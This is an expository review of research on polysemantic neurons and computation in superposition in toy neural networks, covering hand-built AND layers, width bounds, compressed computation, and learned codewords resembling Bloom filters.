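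### Equal loss, different neurons

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, found mixed neurons in a network that does have a hidden ReLU and has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Their data have 512 features, each active with probability 1/64, so about eight are active at a time. A fixed random matrix compresses the features into 64 numbers, from which the network must recover all 512. Because the compression happens before the network, the researchers could change the number of neurons without changing how tightly the features are compressed. In most experiments they used 1,024 neurons, twice the number of features.

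To measure how pure a neuron is, they presented each of the 512 features alone at full strength, then divided the neuron's largest activation by the sum of its activations. A neuron that gives 0.9 for one feature, 0.1 for another and zero for the rest scores 0.9. They counted neurons scoring above 0.999 as monosemantic.

Networks trained at different learning rates reached nearly the same loss with very different neurons. At the highest learning rate in one comparison, 503 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had nearly monosemantic ones. Low learning rates left many mixed neurons, most of which responded to a large share of the features. Jermyn and colleagues could not work out what algorithm the most mixed networks used. They weakly believe that the monosemantic and mixed solutions are separate minima of the loss, with no path of equally low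 loss between them.

Monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, whereas mixed neurons had positive ones. This makes sense because random directions in 64 dimensions typically overlap by about an eighth, so a neuron aligned with one feature receives a little input from all the others. A negative bias stops that small input from activating the neuron, while a positive bias lets it through and keeps the neuron in the range where ReLU leaves its input unchanged.

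The researchers used this difference to control the outcome. They started all the biases near −1, low enough that no neuron fires. Neurons that never fire receive no gradient, so gradient descent can't train them. The researchers therefore added a small decay that pulled the biases toward zero until neurons began to fire, then removed it for the second half of training. With this procedure, networks at every learning rate they tried became highly monosemantic, with no meaningful increase in loss.

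Even these networks kept a group of mixed neurons, slightly more than the number of input dimensions. There were 33 for 32 dimensions, 65 for 64, and 130 for 128. Together they compute a linear function of the input that adjusts the network's confidence in its outputs. A linear function of 64 numbers needs about 64 neurons, although the researchers could not explain the 65th. These neurons are mixed because of the function they compute, and giving the network more neurons did not remove them.

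In a version of the task where the network had to output absolute values, the purer networks had lower loss but were harder to obtain. Starting with negative biases was not enough without either a slower decay or a high learning rate.

### What purity costs

Jermyn and colleagues varied the number of neurons to see when negative starting biases hurt performance. With 16 to 128 neurons, the biases didn't visibly change the loss. With 256 to 512 neurons, which is at most one per feature, the purer networks produced by these biases did slightly worse. With more than 512, they did slightly better. This fits the researchers' tentative view that networks mix features to make up for having too few neurons, but it doesn't explain why networks with 1,024 neurons also became mixed when the biases started near zero.

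Having enough neurons takes a lot of computation. With one neuron per feature, this hidden layer is eight times as wide as its input, compared with the usual four times in a transformer. With 1,024 neurons, it is 16 times as wide. Each neuron has 64 input weights and 512 output weights, so doubling the neurons doubles the layer's computation. The researchers tried to reduce the computation by randomly removing connections, but the loss rose so much that a smaller, fully connected layer performed better with the same amount of computation.

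Extra neurons also don't help if too many features are active at once. When the researchers made features more common, fewer neurons were monosemantic, and almost none were once about 128 features were active at a time. That was twice the number of input dimensions, so the network could no longer recover the features accurately however many neurons it had.

Lecomte and colleagues used L1 regularisation to produce mixed neurons, whereas Jermyn and colleagues found that it could make neurons about as pure as negative biases did. The likely explanation is that the penalty concentrates each feature on few neurons in both networks, which mostly makes neurons purer, but only the linear hidden layer used by Lecomte and colleagues lets two features with opposite signs remain on the same neuron.

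### Telling accident from shortage

The two explanations predict different results when a network gets more neurons. If a shortage of neurons causes the mixing, the mixing should disappear once there is a neuron for every feature and training finds the best solution. In the model of accidental mixing, doubling the width only halves the number of mixed neurons.

Unused neurons are another clue that features share neurons for some reason other than a shortage. If 64 of the 256 neurons in Lecomte and colleagues' smallest network hold two features each, and every feature is represented once, then 64 neurons hold none. One feature from each shared neuron could be moved to an empty one without increasing the loss, which would not be possible in a network short of neurons. In a toy model, researchers can also check the starting weights to see whether the features that ended up together are those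 whose largest weights began on the same neuron with opposite signs. *Incidental polysemanticity* leaves open whether researchers can identify the cause of the sharing from the final weights alone.

Testing large models is harder because nobody has a list of their features. Shi and colleagues argue that labelling neurons cannot settle the question, because labels don't show how many features a layer holds or whether their directions overlap. Recovering more than m features from the layer would be direct evidence of a shortage.

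Mixed neurons may also arise because spreading each feature over several neurons is useful, rather than by accident or for lack of space. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained small networks on logical formulas and found that a feature was often represented by a codeword, a small set of neurons that all perform the same computation. Different codewords shared neurons. If training assigned codewords at random, such sharing would be hard to avoid even with plenty of neurons. Ten features with two neurons each fit into 20 neurons without any overlap, but if each feature gets a random pair, the chance that no two pairs overlap is about one in 26 million. Codewords may be useful because a readout that averages over several neurons is less affected by interference on any one of them.

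Some neurons in language models may only appear to mix unrelated features. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* suggests that a neuron may represent a combination of two correlated features whose connection people have missed. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that inputs expressing different concepts may contain the same word. A neuron that responds to "tie" in texts about clothing and in texts about sports results appears to represent two unrelated concepts, but it may only be detecting the word. Testing the neuron on the same two meanings expressed in other words would help to show whether it represents the concepts or only the word.

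The remedies differ as well. When a layer has too few neurons, researchers can add more or use a method such as a sparse autoencoder to recover the overlapping directions. They could reduce accidental mixing by changing how they train the network, as Jermyn and colleagues did with the starting biases. For networks that are already trained, Lecomte and colleagues proposed copying a mixed neuron, halving the output weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their input weights and continuing training. They hoped that each copy would take over one of the two features, but did not report a test.

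## A hand-built layer that computes every pairwise AND

Elhage and colleagues trained neurons to jointly compute absolute values, but could trace only the main pattern in the resulting weights. Yes-or-no inputs make a shared computation easier to derive. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) designed a layer of ReLU neurons that computes the AND of every pair of n inputs, and derived bounds on its errors.

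The AND of two inputs is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. A single neuron can compute it exactly:

x_i AND x_j = ReLU(x_i + x_j − 1)

Giving each pair of inputs its own neuron takes n(n − 1)/2 neurons, which is 499,500 for 1,000 inputs. A layer in which pairs share neurons can compute the same ANDs with far fewer if only a few inputs are on at once.

### Random wiring

Each neuron in the shared layer has weight 1 on a random subset of the inputs, weight 0 on the others, and a bias of −1. Each subset includes each input independently with probability q. The neuron therefore outputs the number of active inputs in its subset minus one, or zero if there are none. The answer for a pair of inputs is the average activation of the neurons whose subsets contain both.

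With 1,000 inputs, 10,000 neurons and q = 0.1, each subset contains about 100 inputs, and so about 4,950 pairs. Each pair has about 10,000 × 0.1² = 100 neurons. Suppose only inputs 1 and 2 are on. A neuron then outputs 1 if its subset contains both of them and 0 otherwise. All the neurons for the pair (1, 2) output 1, so the answer for that pair is exactly 1. The neurons for the pair (1, 3) all have input 1, and about a tenth of them also have input 2, so the answer is about 0.1. About one in 100 of the neurons for the pair (3, 4) has both active inputs, so the answer is about 0.01.

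Further active inputs raise all the answers. Their expected values are:

| Pair | 2 inputs on | 3 inputs on | 6 inputs on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both members on | 1 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| One member on | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Neither on | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

With six inputs on, a cutoff of 1/2 no longer separates true pairs from false ones. A higher cutoff still does, because the first two rows always differ by 0.9.

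Individual answers vary around these averages. With two inputs on, the answer for a pair with one active member is typically within about 0.03 of 0.1, because it is an average over about 100 neurons. If the layer had only 1,000 neurons, each pair would have ten on average, and about 22 of the 499,500 pairs would have none. A larger q would give each pair more neurons but also increase the false readings, and this tradeoff limits how narrow the layer can be.

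A linear readout can also compute OR and XOR from the ANDs if it has access to the inputs, as it could in a residual stream. The OR of two inputs is x_i + x_j minus their AND, and the XOR (exactly one input on) is x_i + x_j minus twice their AND, so neither function requires extra neurons. For ANDs of three or more inputs, Hänni and colleagues use a more negative bias and larger subsets.

### How wide the layer must be

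The general proof sets q to log² n/√m, so each pair has about log⁴ n neurons. For a fixed number of active inputs, a width of order log⁸ n/ε² is enough to keep every answer within ε of its correct value on every permitted input.

As n grows, log⁸ n eventually becomes tiny compared with the number of pairs, but it is enormous at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues point out that it is about 25 billion for a million inputs, with base-2 logarithms. That is a twentieth of the roughly 500 billion pairs, but dividing by ε² makes it larger than the number of pairs at ε = 0.1. For 1,000 inputs, log⁸ n is about 97 million, or nearly 200 times the number of pairs. These figures ignore an unknown constant factor, but the theorem probably gives no useful guarantee at the size of the worked example, where 10,000 neurons do well. This is partly because the final bound is looser than it needs to be. The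 largest error term in the proof sketch, of order log² n/√m, would by itself require a width of only log⁴ n/ε².

So far, each input has arrived as a separate number. In a transformer, the inputs would arrive as overlapping directions in the residual stream. The layer can measure them without extra neurons by folding the measurements into its input weights, but the overlap adds some interference to each measurement.

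The paper gives two different widths for this case. The abstract and the caption of the first figure give n^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. Theorem 2 and the matching corollary in the appendix give √n/ε², the width Shi and colleagues quote. The 2/3 power also appears in a separate theorem about deep networks.

A rough estimate for the random wiring supports the 2/3 power. With q at about 1/√m, each neuron has about n/√m inputs. Each measurement has a random error of about 1/√m, and these errors add up to about √n/m^(3/4), which is small only if m is well above n^(2/3). Neither power is a limit on the task itself, because another corollary in the paper, which uses dense random weights instead of sparse subsets, lets n grow as any fixed power of m for inputs with exactly k features on.

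### Cleaning up between layers

An error of 0.1 in the layer's output does little harm if no later layer uses that output. If another layer does use it, that layer's own outputs are even less accurate, and the errors can grow exponentially with depth.

To prevent this, the readings need to stay near 0 or 1. A cutoff that separates "on" from "off" is not enough, because the readings may lie arbitrarily close to it on either side. Hänni and colleagues give an example in which a cutoff perfectly separates "on" from "off" for each of two features, but no single MLP layer, however wide, makes their AND separable in the same way.

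Their solution is to follow each AND layer with a layer that corrects errors. The correction layer measures each feature and writes it, as 1 or −1, onto its own random set of about √(m/k) neurons. It then rounds the total on each neuron to a whole number. ReLUs can do the rounding:

round(x) = 3 ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3 ReLU(x − 2/3)

This function turns any reading below 1/3 into 0 and any reading above 2/3 into 1, and it leaves 0.5 unchanged. The full version repeats the step to cover the whole numbers from −2 to 2, since two active features may share a neuron.

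Rounding fails on a neuron if its small errors add up to more than 1/3, or if three or more active features collide. Collisions are rare enough for the readout to average them out. The small errors are the tighter constraint, and by the same estimate as before, they limit the layer to about m^1.5 features. Hänni and colleagues state in their abstract that a deep network of width m can therefore emulate logic circuits of width about m^1.5. The circuit's depth can be any fixed power of its width, and the network uses two layers for each circuit layer. The emulation works on all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs. Shi and colleagues describe the argument as a proof sketch with draft supporting material, so the exact exponent deserves some caution.

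Hänni and colleagues cite what they call weak evidence of error correction in a real model. In experiments by Heimersheim and Mendel, small changes to the activations of GPT-2 small barely altered its output. A network could presumably be insensitive to small changes for other reasons.

### Storing is cheaper than computing

The constructions give sufficient widths, and Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* how many neurons are necessary for a related task. Their network must compute a chosen list of N pairwise ANDs in a given order, and the same architecture must be able to handle every such list by changing only its parameters.

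If the number of active features is fixed, storing N features takes a width of order log N, but computing an arbitrary list of N outputs takes at least order √(N log N). For networks that never err, the proof is a counting argument. N outputs can be ordered in N! ways, and each order is a different function that needs its own parameter setting. B bits of parameters allow 2^B settings, so B must be at least log₂ N!, which grows as N log N. A layer with m inputs and m neurons has m² weights, so m must be at least of order √(N log N).

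For 1,000 outputs, log₂ N! is about 8,530 bits. At 8 bits per weight, that fills a matrix about 33 neurons wide. For a million outputs, the matrix has to be about 1,520 neurons wide. The width grows by a factor of about 46 when the number of outputs grows by a factor of 1,000, while log N only doubles.

Adler and Shavit also give a construction that nearly reaches the bound. It uses about √N log N neurons and a constant number of layers, and its answers are exact, so it can be repeated to any depth. In the random wiring of Hänni and colleagues, each input has its own set of neurons, or codeword, and a pair uses the neurons its two inputs share. Adler and Shavit instead give each output its own codeword and route both of its inputs there. This works well if each input contributes to few outputs. For inputs that contribute to many, they assign codewords to the inputs, as Hänni and colleagues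 do.

The basic construction allows only two active inputs. Allowing k active inputs multiplies the width by about k·2^k·log n. For k = 10, k·2^k alone is more than 10,000.

The lower bound is compatible with the log⁸ n width for computing all pairs because "all pairs" is one fixed function, so the parameters don't have to specify which pairs to compute. The width also doesn't count the readout's connections. In the worked example, the layer has about a million connections, but the readout needs about 50 million because it reads 100 neurons for each of 499,500 pairs.

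For the same reason, the bound does not apply to a network that only has to compute one particular function, which may have a much smaller implementation than a typical member of the family. Other assumptions matter too:

- The step from bits to neurons assumes a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight.
- If the outputs may come in any order, the known bound is weaker.
- Networks may make errors on just under half of the inputs, but only if these are counted among inputs that turn on exactly one of the listed pairs. Otherwise, a network that always answered "off" could score well.

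Adler and Shavit suggest that their result limits how far anyone can compress a model without losing accuracy. This limit would apply to a real model only if its task required this much flexibility, and nobody has shown that it does.

### Fitting whole circuits into one network

Parameter count is also the limit when the shared computations are larger than a single AND. *Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, Apollo Research, 2024) describes how to compress many small networks into one large network. The number that fit depends on their total parameter count, not their neuron count.

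For example, suppose the large network has 1,000 neurons per layer and each small one has ten. Only 100 small networks would fit side by side. But a layer of the large network has a million weights and a layer of a small one has 100, so the large network has enough weights for up to 10,000 small ones, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Part of the mathematics in the original post was wrong. *Circuits in Superposition 2* explains that errors in the first construction grow too much over several layers, and gives a modified construction that fixes this. According to a note added to the original post, the high-level conclusions change very little.

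The corrected version may still need very large networks. *Rotations in Superposition* describes a test with hand-set weights, in which the small networks rotate two-dimensional features. The framework worked when the small networks' weights amounted to less than about 0.4% of the large network's. At that density, the large network must be over 250 times as wide as each small one for sharing neurons to fit in more small networks than giving each one its own neurons. Networks small enough to run on the experimenter's laptop left little room for superposition.

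### What training finds

These constructions don't show that gradient descent would find the same weights. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a network with 1,000 neurons to compute the AND of every pair of 100 clean inputs, with three inputs on at a time. A trainable linear readout produced the 4,950 answers. Since nearly all pairs have no active member in any given example, Newgas weighted the loss so that pairs with zero, one and two active members counted equally.

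Training did not produce sparse random subsets. Every neuron had a substantial weight on every input, and each neuron's weights took only two values, in no apparent pattern. Typical values were 0.1 for about three-quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups. With a bias of 0.05 and no other inputs on, their activations are:

| Weights on the two inputs | Neither on | Only first on | Only second on | Both on |
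|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| −0.25 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last rows and subtracting the middle two gives 0, 0, 0 and 0.25. Multiplying by four gives the AND. Other active inputs add noise to each neuron, and the readout reduces this noise by averaging over each group.

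Every neuron contributes to every answer here, whereas in the worked example of random wiring about 1% of the neurons are used for each pair. Even when Newgas provided as many neurons as pairs, the network did not use a separate neuron for each pair.

To explain why training favors dense weights, Newgas estimates the variance of the noise in each circuit's readout. It is of order k²/m for the dense circuit and, with q set as in the proof, about k/(√m log² n) for the sparse one, so the sparse circuit is noisier when the layer is wide and few inputs are on. This result depends on q shrinking as the layer widens. If q stays at 0.1, the sparse circuit is less noisy, because the same formulas give about 10k²/m for the dense circuit and 9k/m for the sparse one, up to a factor that Newgas assumes is the same for both. The formulas also leave out the sparse circuit's systematic false readings. The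 estimate is therefore only a partial explanation, and the choice of loss may also matter, as it does for networks trained to compute many ReLUs.

The dense circuit also depends on sparse inputs. When ten or more of the 100 inputs were on, training often produced a cruder solution, especially if there were no more neurons than inputs. Some networks output roughly 0.4(x_i + x_j), which is not an AND. In others, the input weights stayed at their random starting values and the network relied entirely on the readout.

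Adler and colleagues found a different kind of circuit in the networks where they identified codewords. One of these networks had 16 inputs, 16 neurons and a single output. The inputs were divided into eight pairs, and the output had to be on if both inputs in at least one pair were on. Among the neurons with positive output weights, the two inputs in a pair had almost identical weights, so each pair had its own codeword. For instance, inputs 3 and 11 formed a pair and had positive weights on the same six neurons. Inputs 3 and 4 belonged to different pairs and shared only two of these neurons. When inputs 3 and 4 were both on, a neuron with a negative output weight helped cancel the false signal.

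The researchers used the codewords to recover the formula from the first layer's weights alone. For each input, they looked for the other input whose weights had the most similar pattern of sizes. When the network had enough training data to learn the task well, this method found nearly all the pairs.

These circuits are more like Adler and Shavit's construction, which assigns codewords to outputs, than like random wiring. Much of the difference from Newgas's network probably comes from the tasks. When every pair matters equally, no two inputs have a special reason to share a codeword, but here only eight of the 120 possible pairs mattered.

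The result is weaker evidence for computation in superposition. Eight neurons would be enough to give each pair its own neuron, and a network with one output never has to distinguish the eight ANDs. Adler and colleagues also trained networks with 16, 32 and 64 neurons on growing lists of four-input ANDs, again with a single output. Training errors began when the number of ANDs reached roughly the number of neurons. The theoretical limit of about m²/log m outputs is far higher, but it applies to two-input ANDs, and the construction that comes close to it assumes at most two active inputs.

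### Why a successful probe proves little

Researchers often look for computed features with a probe, a readout trained to predict some property from a network's activations. Hänni and colleagues proved that random, untrained layers already allow a linear readout of every pairwise AND. Their proof covers layers with Gaussian weights and no biases, and the width only has to be of order 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

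The mechanism is easiest to see if every weight is randomly 1 or −1. To compute the AND of two inputs, we take the average activation of the neurons whose weights for those inputs have the same sign, and subtract the average for the neurons whose weights have opposite signs. If only one input is on, half the neurons in each group receive 1 and half receive −1, so both groups average 1/2 after the ReLU and the difference is 0. If both inputs are on, the same-sign neurons receive 2 or −2 and average 1 after the ReLU, while the opposite-sign neurons receive 0, so the difference is 1.

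If at least one input in the pair is off, other active inputs do not change the expected answer. If both are on, other active inputs weaken the signal, to 1/2 with one extra input and roughly in proportion to 1/√k after that. The readout has to amplify the signal to compensate, which also amplifies the noise. Newgas's trained network combines the groups in the same way, adding those with matching signs and subtracting the others, so its mechanism is close to one that random weights already provide.

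If a probe can tell from a language model's activations whether a text is both French and about law, that doesn't show that the model learned to compute this combination, or that it uses it. Hänni and colleagues suggest that the same effect may explain why Marks could probe language models for the XOR of arbitrary pairs of concepts. They warn that some of the features that sparse autoencoders recover may also play no part in the model's later computation.

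Probes can still be informative despite the theorem. The theorem's readout uses the layer's known weights, whereas a real probe has to learn from a limited number of examples, and the proof doesn't guarantee that it will succeed. Researchers can therefore train the same probe on an untrained layer of the same width and see whether the trained layer does better. To find out whether the model uses the AND, researchers have to intervene, for example by changing the activations along the AND's direction without changing the readings of the two inputs, and check whether the output changes accordingly.

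## Training 50 neurons to compute 100 functions

An AND combines two inputs by definition, so a neuron trained on ANDs may mix features because the task requires it. If a layer must instead compute the same simple function of each of 100 inputs separately, the functions themselves don't require mixing, so any sharing of neurons between inputs is easier to interpret.

### One neuron excites, another inhibits

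Elhage and colleagues chose the absolute value for such a test. Their network computes

h = ReLU(W_1 x)
y′ = ReLU(W_2 h + b)

with inputs between −1 and 1 and a squared error weighted by importance. In the network they traced, most neurons computed ReLU(x) or ReLU(−x) for one feature, as in the solution without sharing. The exceptions formed two pairs, and both pairs worked in the same way.

In each pair, one neuron handles two features with unequal weights. Suppose its input is 2x_1 − ½x_2, and it adds half its activation to output 1 and twice its activation to output 2. If x_1 = 0.6 and x_2 = 0, the activation is 1.2. Output 1 receives 0.6, which is correct, but output 2 receives 2.4 when it should be zero. If x_2 = −0.6 and x_1 = 0, the activation is 0.3. Output 2 receives the correct 0.6, and output 1 receives only 0.15 when it should be zero. The first feature therefore interferes with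 the second much more than the second does with the first. With equal weights, each would add an error of 0.6 to the other's output.

The second neuron in the pair corrects the large error. It fires when x_1 is positive and has a strong negative weight to output 2. If it subtracts at least 2.4 in the example, the output ReLU sets the total to zero. Errors remain when both features are active. With x_1 = x_2 = 0.6, the shared neuron adds 1.8 to output 2, the second neuron in the pair subtracts 2.4, and the neuron for positive x_2 adds 0.6, so the output is 0 instead of 0.6.

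Elhage and colleagues believe that the few weights this pattern leaves unexplained act as small biases on some inputs. They could not use the loss to measure how much sharing helped, because sharing appeared only when they made the features sparser, which changed the task. Measuring the benefit requires using the same data to compare a trained network with a solution that doesn't share neurons.

### A network that beat its baseline

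Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, made this comparison with a model they built to test parameter decomposition, a way of splitting a network's weights into meaningful parts. The model has 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1, and a residual stream with 1,000 entries. Each input x_i has a fixed random unit vector e_i, and the stream starts as the sum of the x_i e_i. An MLP layer of 50 ReLU neurons takes the stream as input and adds its result back to the stream. Output i is the dot product of the final stream with e_i, and its target is x_i + ReLU(x_i). Since the residual connection already carries x_i, the MLP layer apparently has to compute 100 ReLUs.

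The naive solution gives each neuron one input and ignores the other 50 inputs. The average of ReLU(x)² is 1/6 when x is uniform between −1 and 1, so ignoring half the inputs gives a loss of 1/12, or about 0.083, per active input. The trained network had a lower loss and treated all 100 inputs about equally, with several neurons contributing to each. When a single input was 1, its output was about 1.6 instead of 2. The researchers expected the squared error to cause this shortfall, because scaling up the outputs would also have scaled up the noise.

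Although the lower loss looked like a sign of computation in superposition, Braun and colleagues suspected that the network's solution depended less on sparsity than such computation should. Their experiments were inconclusive, so they called the phenomenon *compressed computation* to distinguish it from computation in superposition.

### Where the advantage came from

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the random directions. (Stefan Heimersheim is an author of this paper, the original one and the later repair.) Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are only nearly perpendicular, with a typical overlap of about 0.03. The residual connection therefore gives each output its own input plus a little of every other active input, and the MLP layer has to cancel the extra part. If W_E is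 the matrix whose columns are the e_i, subtracting the residual connection's contribution from the target leaves

ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − W_Eᵀ W_E

The diagonal of M is zero, and its other entries are the overlaps with their signs reversed.

The extra term can make the task easier. Take two features, one neuron and an M whose two off-diagonal entries are both 1/3, with one feature active at a time. The layer should output (1, 1/3) when x_1 = 1 and (1/3, 1) when x_2 = 1. If the neuron reads x_1 + x_2 and writes (2/3, 2/3), each output is off by 1/3. On negative inputs the neuron is off, and one output is wrong by a third of the input. The average loss is about 0.056. If M is zero, the best possible loss is 0.083, whether the neuron serves one feature or is shared between both.

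This neuron gives the same pair of outputs for either feature, so it hasn't computed two functions. Its loss is lower because M has made the two targets more alike. In the full model, M makes some combinations of the 100 inputs matter more than others, so 50 neurons can reduce the loss by responding to the 50 combinations that matter most.

Bhagat and colleagues tested this account by training a one-layer network directly on ReLU(x) + Mx. An M calculated from a random embedding reproduced the original results, and a random symmetric M matched them almost exactly. With M = 0, the network did not beat the naive loss on sparse inputs. As they increased the size of a random M, the loss fell until the entries were typically about 0.03, then rose. Extending the two-feature calculation to 100 features and a random symmetric M gives a minimum at about the same size. The original model's overlaps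 were close to this value, which probably helps explain why Braun and colleagues found an advantage with a 1,000-entry stream but had worse results with narrower ones.

M might also have only helped training find a good solution, which would then work without M. To check, the researchers trained a network with M, then continued training it on clean targets. Its loss immediately returned to the naive level.

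The weights also gave evidence of M's role. An eigenvector of M is a combination of inputs that M simply multiplies by a number, called the eigenvalue. The neurons' input and output directions lay mostly in the space spanned by the roughly 50 eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues. The product W_out W_in preserved roughly the top 50 directions and strongly weakened the rest. Its entries were strongly correlated with those of M.

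Finally, the researchers tried to build the solution from M alone. They factorised M into two matrices, one with no negative entries, which they used as the input weights. The resulting network beat the naive loss over a range of sizes of M, and its loss rose and fell in much the same way as the trained network's. But its loss did not get as low, and its weights were less sparse. Bhagat and colleagues therefore showed that the advantage depends on M, but they did not fully work out how the trained network uses it.

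### Why squared error favours ignoring half the features

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) fixed the model in two steps. They first removed the residual connection, which makes M zero, and fed the 100 inputs directly to the 50 neurons. Each input was active with probability 0.02. When trained on squared error, the network still computed the functions for half the inputs and ignored the rest. They then replaced the squared error with the fourth power of the error, and the network learned all 100 functions about equally well.

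They chose the fourth power because it penalises large errors more heavily. The neurons have no biases, so when only one input is active and positive, every output is proportional to it. Setting each input to 1 in turn gives 100 sets of outputs, which form the columns of a 100 × 100 matrix. The target is the identity matrix, but with 50 neurons the matrix can have rank at most 50. By a standard theorem on low-rank approximation, the squared errors must then add up to at least 50. The naive solution achieves exactly 50, with 50 errors of size 1, so no solution can have a lower squared error on these inputs.

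No choice of weights can therefore beat the naive solution on squared error for inputs with one active feature. Sharing neurons can only spread the error over more outputs. If the sum of squared errors stays fixed, spreading the error lowers the sum of absolute errors raised to any power above 2 and increases the sum for any power below 2.

The experiments fit this argument. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, and each produced a shared solution. They measured how evenly a network treats its features by dividing the standard deviation of the 100 features' errors by their mean. A network that handles half the features perfectly and ignores the others scores 1. The score was 0.999 under squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 under the higher exponents.

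The rank limit also shows what the network gives up. When the researchers activated one feature alone, its output was about 0.81 times the correct value. With only 50 neurons, reaching 0.81 on every feature forces an active feature to leak into the other 99 outputs, with a typical error of at least 0.08 on each. For one feature with value 1, the errors are at least:

| Solution | Error on its own output | Typical error on each other output | Sum of squares | Sum of fourth powers |
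|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, feature served | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Naive, feature ignored | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared neurons | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.006 |

The naive solution averages 0.5 in each of the last two columns. On these inputs, the shared solution's squared error is therefore at least 38% higher, though its fourth-power error is far lower. On the full training distribution, where two inputs are active on average, the naive solution's fourth-power loss was about 28 times the trained network's.

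This matters for interpreting the paper's main comparison, in which the trained network has a much lower squared error per feature than the naive solution. The comparison measures each output only when its own input is positive, so it omits the error that other inputs cause in outputs that should be zero. The trained network approximates 100 functions with 50 neurons, but with many small errors instead of a few large ones.

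### The learned codewords

The trained input weights fall into two separate groups, one around 0.34 and the other around −0.02. Each feature has large weights to 5 to 7 neurons, which form its codeword. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords, so two codewords share about half a neuron on average, and many pairs share none.

Suppose one feature is active with value 0.5. The neurons in its codeword receive about 0.17, and the others receive about −0.01, which ReLU turns into zero. If the value is −0.5, the signs are reversed, so the neurons in the codeword output zero and the others output only about 0.01. The network's output therefore stays near zero, as it should.

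The readout is close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights. The pseudoinverse is the linear map that comes closest, in squared error, to undoing a map that has no exact inverse. Because the codewords overlap so little, this is roughly the same as reading each feature from the neurons in its own codeword. The readout also shrinks every answer, which produces the slope of 0.81. A larger slope would make active features more accurate but increase the leaks onto the many inactive outputs.

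To test whether the choice of neurons identifies a feature, the researchers took the activations produced by one feature and moved them onto another feature's codeword. They did this for every pair of features with codewords of equal length, and the second feature's output was always the largest. This experiment intervenes on the mechanism itself. No such intervention had been done on the original compressed-computation model when its low loss was the main evidence that features shared neurons.

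They also asked how much of the loss a simplified description recovers. They kept the codewords but replaced all the large input weights with one number and all the small ones with another. A third number set the scale of the pseudoinverse readout. With the best three numbers, the loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network. The description also needs the list of codewords, but the particular list turned out to matter little:

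| Input weights | Readout | Fourth-power loss, relative to the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Random codewords, two values | Pseudoinverse | 1.90 |
| Designed codewords with little overlap, two values | Pseudoinverse | 1.12 |
| Trained codewords, two values | Pseudoinverse | 1.13 |
| Trained codewords, two values | Trained | 1.06 |
| Trained codewords, each weight fitted separately | Pseudoinverse | 1.05 |
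| Trained weights | Trained | 1.00 |

Each designed codeword had five neurons, and every neuron belonged to the same number of codewords. The researchers started from a random arrangement and repeatedly swapped neurons between codewords when this did not increase the overlaps. Reducing the overlaps helps more than the even distribution does. The same swaps took random codewords from 1.90 to 1.36.

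The remaining 13% comes from the exact sizes of the input weights and from the readout, both of which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim only partly understand. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights, which accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in the large weights. But when the researchers fitted separate weights to a designed code in which every neuron belonged to equally many codewords, the weights varied almost as much, so something besides the number of codewords per neuron must affect them.

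Restoring the random embedding but not the residual connection gave nearly identical results. Networks with 1,000 features and 500 neurons also spread their errors evenly, although the researchers did not check whether these networks had learned codewords.

The codewords partly resemble the sparse random wiring that Hänni and colleagues designed for ANDs, but this network computes a continuous function of each input. Newgas trained a network to compute ANDs, and it learned a dense circuit, so training does not always favour sparse codewords. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) points out that a layer much narrower than its number of features is compatible with several mechanisms. Showing how this network works required the interventions and the simplified description, because the counts of 100 features and 50 neurons could not by themselves identify computation in superposition.

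### A network that learned a Bloom filter

In *neural networks learn bloom filters*, Gibson (2026) found similar codewords in a network trained on a different task with a more ordinary loss. The input is the sum of a few tokens' vectors, each multiplied by a random positive weight. The network must assign equal probability to those tokens and zero to all others. The vocabulary has many more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions.

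A Bloom filter is a data structure for checking whether an item belongs to a set. Each item has a few assigned positions in a row of bits, and adding the item switches those bits on. To look up an item, the filter checks whether all its bits are on. It never misses a member, but it occasionally accepts a non-member because members have switched on all of its bits. For example, if the set contains items with positions {1, 4, 7} and {2, 4, 9}, the filter will also accept an item with positions {1, 2, 9}.

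Gibson's network appears to do much the same. Its input weights again fall into two groups, which give each token a codeword. The residual stream starts with larger values where codewords overlap or where a token has a large weight. The MLP layer flattens these differences, leaving roughly the same value at every position that any of the tokens uses. Each token's score then depends on how much of its codeword lies within those positions. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, magnifies the gap between a complete match and a nearly complete one.

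The network also makes the same kind of mistake as a Bloom filter. When the input tokens' codewords happen to cover another token's codeword, that token receives about the same probability as the correct ones. A token with one uncovered position receives much less. Overlap between the active codewords therefore makes these mistakes less likely on a given input, because the codewords cover fewer positions and are less likely to include another token's codeword by chance. In the ReLU network, by contrast, overlap between active features causes interference.

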